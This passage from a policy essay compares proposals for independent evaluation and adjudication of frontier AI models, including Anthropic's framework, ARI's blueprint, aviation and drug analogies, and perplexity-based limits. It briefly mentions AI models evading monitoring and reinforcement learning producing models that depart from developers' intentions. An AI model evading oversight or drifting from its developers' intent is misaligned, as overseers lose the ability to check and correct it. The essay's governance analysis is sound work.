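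Anthropic (2026) went further in a framework for governments that it published in June. It would require large developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
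- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, block further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The third ground is a very good idea because it would make a hurried test itself a reason to block a release. Today a company can give an evaluator a few days with a model and report a clean result.

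Anthropic presents the power to block as one of several "possible approaches". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released alongside the framework. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks.

One optional safeguard in Anthropic's framework would stop the agency from acting on "its own assessment of risk". That would leave the decision to the evaluator. If the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger, the agency could not act, even if its own scientists had found it. Who picks the evaluator therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random "in high-stakes cases". If the evaluator's finding is what allows the government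 to act, every case is high-stakes, and random assignment should be the rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised California's law for having no minimum standard, wants the government to decide. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards, test models against the thresholds in each developer's framework, and place standing teams of examiners with developers. Accredited private firms might later share the work, but only the government could impose consequences. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute.

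ARI also wrote a fictional example in which a company called Unicorn AI tells the government 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. Federal testers get 30 days with a version that lacks its safeguards. Unicorn's own test had put the model just below its hacking threshold, but the testers have better tools and find that it is above the threshold. Unicorn gets a letter and seven days to respond. It agrees to rerun its evaluation and add safeguards, and internal use stops in the meantime.

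Cases like this most need an adjudicator, and the procedure is quick, but in the story the company gives in. Another company might rerun its tests, get the same result and still believe the testers were wrong. ARI sets out court review for emergency orders, which lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them, but it describes no similar appeal against an ordinary finding. The exchange with Unicorn also never becomes public, so other developers learn nothing from it until the standards next change.

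An international body would avoid a gap in all of these proposals, since no national agency can inspect a model that a foreign company uses only at home. The red-lines campaign and the leaders who signed September's call both want an international institution, but neither has settled whose finding would count. States would also have to let inspectors in. The American order of June 2026 would have barred foreign inspectors from Anthropic's two newest models. Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested a different approach, in which American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to look hard for faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them and to copy what they see.

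| Design | Who makes the determination | Main evidence | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | The company | The company's records | Nothing binding to contest |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, with a graded outside opinion | Models, internal records and staff interviews | The company can correct factual errors |
| Anthropic's framework | The evaluator finds the risk and an agency acts on it | Company reports and an outside evaluation | Fast court review, as an option |
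| ARI's blueprint | The government | Resident examiners and government tests | Courts, for emergency orders |
| International body | Not settled | Whatever states agree to show | Not settled |

A binding decision could also make companies less careful. If an official clearance protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would bear even less of H and have less reason to volunteer bad news. Both Anthropic and ARI would prevent this by giving developers no immunity for complying.

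### Aircraft and drugs

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it and can ground the aircraft later.

As in aviation, a regulator could approve a model before release and withdraw the approval if something went wrong, provided the developer had not published the model's weights. But aviation's safety standards would not carry over to AI. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will fail because they understand the physics and have long records of how parts wear out. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. An aircraft also stays much the same between inspections, while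 a model can gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools.

The FAA's experience with Boeing shows how an independent regulator can come to rely on the company it oversees. The agency has never had enough staff to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did a large share of that work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

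An AI regulator would be at least as short of staff and would face the same temptation to delegate. Delegation can work, and most aircraft that went through this system are very safe. But a regulator that delegates must still be able to notice when its delegates are wrong. ARI would require the government to permanently carry out some examinations itself in every area of risk, partly so that it can reproduce the private firms' work.

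The response to the second crash also supports having more than one authority. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. A second AI regulator could likewise act on a danger that the developer's home government had missed or chosen to ignore, if it had enough access to judge the danger for itself.

Drug approval is closer to a rule-out standard. The manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe and effective, and an inconclusive trial normally means no approval. The manufacturer pays for the trials and produces most of the evidence, while the regulator examines the data and decides. This division of labour would suit AI, because a government with the raw results and staff who could judge the quality of the tests would not need to match every company's laboratory.

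The evidence is much weaker for AI, though. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to patients and record what happens to them. No one can run a trial of a catastrophe, so evaluators have to use substitutes such as written plans and practice targets.

The other difference is speed. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process, by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete. Trials take up much of that time, so an AI regulator need not be nearly as slow. But critics have long complained that drug regulators are blamed for approving a harmful drug and get very little blame for delaying a good one, much like the regulator in the example who bears a tenth of C. Amodei, who wants binding rules for AI, shares some of this concern. He worries that drug agencies will hold up the medicines that AI helps to discover.

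He also doesn't expect the aviation comparison to last. The most powerful systems may come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", in which case he thinks governments may need more aggressive measures.

### Objections to an adjudicator

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has made the best-known attack on the idea. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts his argument. The DMV, the state office where Americans get driving licences, is notorious for its queues, and Sacks predicts that an AI agency would also "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. He also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

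Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI content. Neither reply does much to address the concern about queues, because restaurant inspectors are numerous and work from a checklist, and labelling rules don't delay a model's release.

A deadline is a better answer. In ARI's example, the government has 30 days, with extra time only if it gives a reason in writing, and the company can go ahead if the testers find nothing. A delay of about a month matters, but it would hardly decide a race with China. The drawback is that an overworked agency would clear models by doing nothing. Under a strict rule-out standard, models would instead be held until the agency acted, and Sacks would be right to worry about the queues.

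The agency would also have to find the staff. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. ARI believes that the government can build enough expertise, and that the volume of work is more likely to be a problem. In ARI's fictional scenario, a company called Unicorn is the twelfth to come under the system and has a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners. Teams of that size at all twelve companies would need 120 to 144 people, not counting the specialists who test the models. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, so the plan would need more than three times as many qualified people, though that is still a small number for a national regulator.

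Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting to capture the regulator. Kahn quotes Amodei's reply that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Anthropic's framework exempts most start-ups. It covers a developer only if its models need more than 10^25 operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That makes it hard to believe that Anthropic aims to crush small competitors. But the exemption would also let a small company release a dangerous model that it had trained cheaply. Anthropic partly recognises this problem when it suggests adding a capability threshold later.

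Capture can also happen slowly, as examiners come to see things the way the company does. ARI would route private examiners' fees through a government fund, limit how much of their income can come from one developer, restrict job moves between examiners and companies, and rotate the teams. But a newly rotated team would have to relearn what ARI praises in its own example of an examiner who, after two years at a company, can tell its rigorous tests from its perfunctory ones.

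Personal ties are harder to regulate. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part, said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier developers. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

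The field is small, so a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Disclosure and waiting periods help with ties to companies. The complaint about evaluators' links with effective altruism is about values, since a person who worries more about catastrophe will put a higher number on H. An adjudicator shouldn't choose that number. If a legislature sets the standard of proof in advance, the adjudicator only has to judge whether the evidence meets it, and people with different values are more likely to agree on that.

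Politics is the objection I would expect to weigh most with the developers themselves, after June 2026.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order against Anthropic's models came two days after Amodei's essay called for mandatory testing. An official with a grudge could use a power to block models in this way, though the timing proves nothing about the motive for this order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described American policy as a shift towards "ad hoc government control". It also reported that a directive of June 5 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A government that both buys from AI companies and judges their models could easily confuse the two roles.

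Yet all this happened without an adjudicator. The government could already take a model off the market, and no AI-specific law set out what it had to prove. Anthropic suggests a statute that lists the grounds for doing so, requires equal treatment of similar models and provides fast court review. This would make a political decision harder to disguise but would not rule one out, which strengthens the case for a body independent of ministers.

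Some campaigners object from the other side, arguing that a system built around evaluations lets companies carry on until an outsider proves that a model is dangerous. They think companies should have to prove safety first because experts disagree so widely about the risks. Their criticism fits the last of Anthropic's four grounds, which requires a finding of significant risk. It fits ARI's plan less well, because a dispute over safeguards stops the work until someone resolves it. Evaluations can be used whether the law requires proof of danger or proof of safety, but the law has to specify what happens when they are inconclusive. Otherwise it will usually favour the company, since its model is already running.

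### Could a number replace the judge?

Many of these objections would disappear if a measurement could show whether a threshold had been crossed. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that perplexity could "inform shared safety standards".

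In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

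Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

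Perplexity is a single number that reflects both better algorithms and extra computing power, unlike a count of training operations, which misses better algorithms. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called it an excellent research tool and published his company's figures in reply. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

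Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

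Companies could also cheat easily by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit that covered only pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

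A shared limit would first require comparable measurements. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies' loss figures are not comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. The same model will score better on repetitive text than on surprising text. Companies would need to test on the same secret collection of text, and someone outside them would have to keep it.

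Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but someone would again have to judge whether a threshold had been crossed. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic could be above or below a doubling, depending on the method.

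A perfect measure could show that a model had reached a limit, but Pachocki's plan would still require someone to decide whether the company understands the model well enough to go past it. OpenAI made the same sort of judgment about its own safeguards for Astra. Numbers are more useful for starting a review, as the count of operations does in the EU. If reaching any one of several limits started a review, a company would have to cheat on all of them to avoid one.

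### What a dispute procedure needs

An adjudicator is of little use if nobody can bring it a case. An adjudication system seems to need at least six parts, and a company could adopt most of them by contract without waiting for a law.

1. Standing, meaning the right to raise a finding and get a decision on it. Evaluators, employees, other companies and independent researchers should all have it, if they can give specific evidence that a named model may have crossed a named threshold. This need not cause a flood. Casper and his co-authors found 211 adverse findings in about three and a half years, or roughly five a month across all developers, though a formal right would probably attract more.
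2. Access to the evidence. The adjudicator should see everything that the company's own decision-makers saw. The person who raised the finding need not, if an independent expert can examine the secret material for them. If the company withholds something, the adjudicator should be free to assume that it is unfavourable, as courts sometimes do. The company can then keep its secret, but not gain from it.
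3. A deadline. ARI's seven days for a reply and 30 days for tests are a reasonable starting point for a question about one model. A question about the pace of a company's research would take longer, since METR needed eleven weeks.
4. Written reasons. The adjudicator should publish what standard it applied, which evidence it relied on and why it rejected the losing argument, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic's framework has a good test for redacted risk reports, that a reader should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. Reasons also fix the meaning of a threshold for the next case. A ruling on Anthropic's research threshold would have had to say which period counts as the baseline, and a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to say what "in conjunction with" applied to.
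5. Interim safeguards, which protect people while the case is open.
6. An appeal, open to whoever raised the finding as well as to the developer.

The same formula shows how likely a crossing must be to justify each interim safeguard. If unnecessary filters do 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 99, filters are justified at a probability of 1%. If an unnecessary halt does 50 units of harm, the cut-off is 50 ÷ 149, or about 34%. A credible finding could therefore justify filters, monitoring or tighter security on the day someone files it, while a halt should normally wait for stronger evidence. The exception is an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, which should wait for the decision because a few weeks' delay does much less harm than a permanent mistake.

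On appeal, a court can check whether the adjudicator followed its rules and treated similar companies alike, but few judges could say whether a hacking test was sound. A second panel of experts, who had no part in the first decision, should review the science. The safeguards should stay on during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could remove them by appealing. They should lapse after a fixed period without a ruling, as ARI proposes for emergency orders, so that the adjudicator can't keep them in place indefinitely by never finishing the case.
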